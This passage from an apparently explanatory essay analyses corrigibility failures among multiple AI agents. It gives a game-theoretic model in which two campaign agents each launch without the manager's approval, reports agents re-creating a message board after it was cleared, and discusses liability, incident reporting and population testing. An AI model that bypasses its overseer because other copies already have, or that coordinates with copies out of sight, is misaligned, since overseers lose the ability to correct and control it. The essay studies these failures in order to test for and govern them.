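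Now let two agents control two advertising campaigns under one marketing manager. If only one campaign runs, its value is u₁ or u₂. If both run, the firm splits its budget and the value is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48, again with a standard deviation of 1. Since 0.48 is just below the limit, each agent would wait if the other campaign were off. But suppose the second agent launches without asking. The first agent then expects the following:

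| First agent's choice | Value it expects |
|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 |
| Wait for the manager | −0.18 |
| Switch off | −0.48 |

The first agent now does best by launching. If it waits, the manager might let the other campaign run alone, which the first agent expects to be the worst outcome. The second agent reasons the same way, and the only equilibrium without random choices is for both to bypass the manager.

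Agrawal and colleagues show that the relevant quantity is the agent's marginal contribution, the difference its action makes given what the other agent is doing. This is again the one-copy effect. For the first agent it is 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂, with a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. With these values, the condition above gives a limit of 0.16, which the mean exceeds.

The problem disappears if the joint value is u₁ + u₂, because the first agent's marginal contribution is then u₁ whatever the other agent does. An agent that waits when alone therefore also waits when it is with others. This extends to any number of agents. Agrawal and colleagues call the additive case a knife-edge and report failures with many other ways of combining the values.

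The advertising agents have opposite beliefs, which copies of one model might not. If both agents expected the same value from both campaigns, the mean of the marginal contribution would be zero, and each would wait even if the other had launched. But copies with identical beliefs can still both act. Suppose two copies each expect 0.4 from either action alone, and taking both actions adds a bonus of 0.15. Each copy would wait if it were alone. If one acts, the other's contribution has a mean of 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5, so both copies acting is an equilibrium. Copies with different instructions may also develop different beliefs, as the three copies that had to rewrite one program in different languages soon did.

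The result depends on the overseer being fallible. A human who always chose the best option would give the agents no reason to bypass the decision, because all of them receive the same payoff. In the advertising example, the manager approves a campaign worth 0.5 about 62% of the time. If that rose to 78% (β = 0.4), each agent would rather wait even when the other had launched. The model also assumes that the agents choose simultaneously, cannot communicate, know each other's beliefs and do not revise them. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had earlier looked for beliefs that keep agents corrigible in two special two-player cases, including one where a defending agent faces an adversary.

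For the same reason, better credit assignment would not fix the failure in this model. Each agent already receives the whole result. Agrawal and colleagues suggest rewards that make agents take account of their effects on one another. This could help where payoffs differ, but here each agent's reward already includes those effects. Their other suggestions, such as designing tasks so that the agents' contributions roughly add up, or rewarding agents for all waiting together, fit the model better. An earlier version of the paper gives an example in which communication might be enough. Two countries' defence systems each get 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are equilibria, so the systems need only a credible way to settle on the better one.

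This is all theory, and language models don't calculate expected values from bell curves, but it suggests a simple test. Researchers could order one copy to stop, then order a whole team to stop, and compare how many comply. They could also check whether the remaining copies pick up the stopped copy's work. The Hugging Face incident suggests why this second check matters. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without noticing what it was, but the policy that produced the board was still in place, and the agents eventually set up another.

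### Responsibility when many parties run one model

The fleet and the team of a thousand each had a single owner, but language models often don't. One company trains a model, hundreds of others deploy it, and their customers tell it what to do. If the copies cause harm together, it isn't obvious who should have prevented it.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), sorts deployments by how much governance the agents share. In the first tier, one organisation governs every agent, as when an insurer runs its own claims-processing agents. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, for example in a marketplace. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority. A control that an organisation can apply alone in the first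 tier may require an agreement in the second and public infrastructure in the third. The report identifies who could act on each risk and where no existing party can, but it makes no policy recommendations.

These tiers describe who governs the agents, not whether the agents run the same model. When the agents do run the same model, its developer links otherwise unrelated copies. The parties differ in what they can change and observe.

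| Party | What it can change | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The policy itself | Use on its own servers, but not of downloaded copies |
| Deployer | Prompts, tools and number of copies | Its own copies |
| Operator of a shared system | Limits and rules for access | Every agent on the system |
| User | The request | Usually one copy |

This gives a rough way to allocate duties. If swapping the model removes the harm, the developer is best placed to prevent it. If limiting requests removes the harm regardless of which model is used, the operator of the shared system is best placed to prevent it. Often both will be true, and then there is a good case for trying the cheaper or quicker remedy first. A deployer may be unable to detect the problem at all, because its own copies look normal.

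Under negligence law, causation is harder to prove against companies that each run one copy than against the developer. The basic test is whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Suppose that each of the 100 copies using the help service, which fails when more than 60 ask at once, belongs to a different company. If all of them ask, each company can truthfully say that the service would have failed without its request. The test measures the one-copy effect, which is zero. Courts in many countries relax the test when several causes combine, but a claimant may still have to find and sue many defendants. Applied to the developer, the same test measures the policy effect, because a different policy would have changed every request. That establishes only causation. Whether the developer was at fault also depends on what it could have foreseen, and a population test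 that it ran, or could easily have run, would be strong evidence of that.

Incident-reporting rules are a poor fit for harm made of many small acts. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, including harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". If 100,000 copies make the same mistake and each loses its user $12,000, the total is $1.2 billion, but it is unclear whether that is one incident or 100,000. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or evading control. A cartel among sellers' agents would not obviously qualify. New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach with a shorter deadline, so it probably has much the same gap.

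The EU's AI Act is broader in some respects. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads "directly or indirectly" to certain harms, including serious harm to health, property or the environment and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The word "indirectly" could cover harm that arises through interactions. The Act also recognises risks that spread at scale from the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers must report serious incidents. But somebody still has to notice that many minor events are connected, and a deployer who sees only a few of them has little reason to report any. To address this, a rule could ask developers to count similar events across deployments over a set period and report the total.

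### Are population tests worth the cost?

Testing many copies together is expensive. The thousand-agent run used about 2 billion output tokens. At $40 per million, the list price in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), that comes to about $80,000, not counting the text the agents read. Ten runs with each of two policies would cost $1.6 million and provide only twenty observations.

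Most tests don't need a thousand agents. The 100-agent runs were enough to show that a shared machine would be overloaded. In the naming game, Flint and colleagues predicted the behaviour of a million copies from one table of measured probabilities. The developer can screen many versions cheaply in small groups and pay for large runs only where results change with size. A staged release creates a population experiment that the company has to run anyway, and the extra work is mostly choosing the stages at random and recording outcomes for everybody.

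A more serious objection is that test populations may not resemble real ones. Copies in a test tend to have similar prompts and no outside contacts, and some models can tell that they are in a simulation. Seeding the test with contexts from real use, with the users' permission, would help vary the prompts. It also helps to compare versions, because a test market may correctly show that a new version fixes prices more often than the old one even if it poorly estimates how often agents will do so in a real market. Even this comparison can fail. In the naming game, changing only which copies met each other reversed some results, so a comparison deserves more trust if it holds under several arrangements.

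Real deployments are also unrepresentative, because they rarely include the events that matter most. If a citywide power cut happens once a year on average, a two-week trial has about a 4% chance of including one. A developer who relied on the trial alone would probably release the policy without having seen the whole fleet ask for help at once. In a simulator, the developer can simulate a power cut on the first day.
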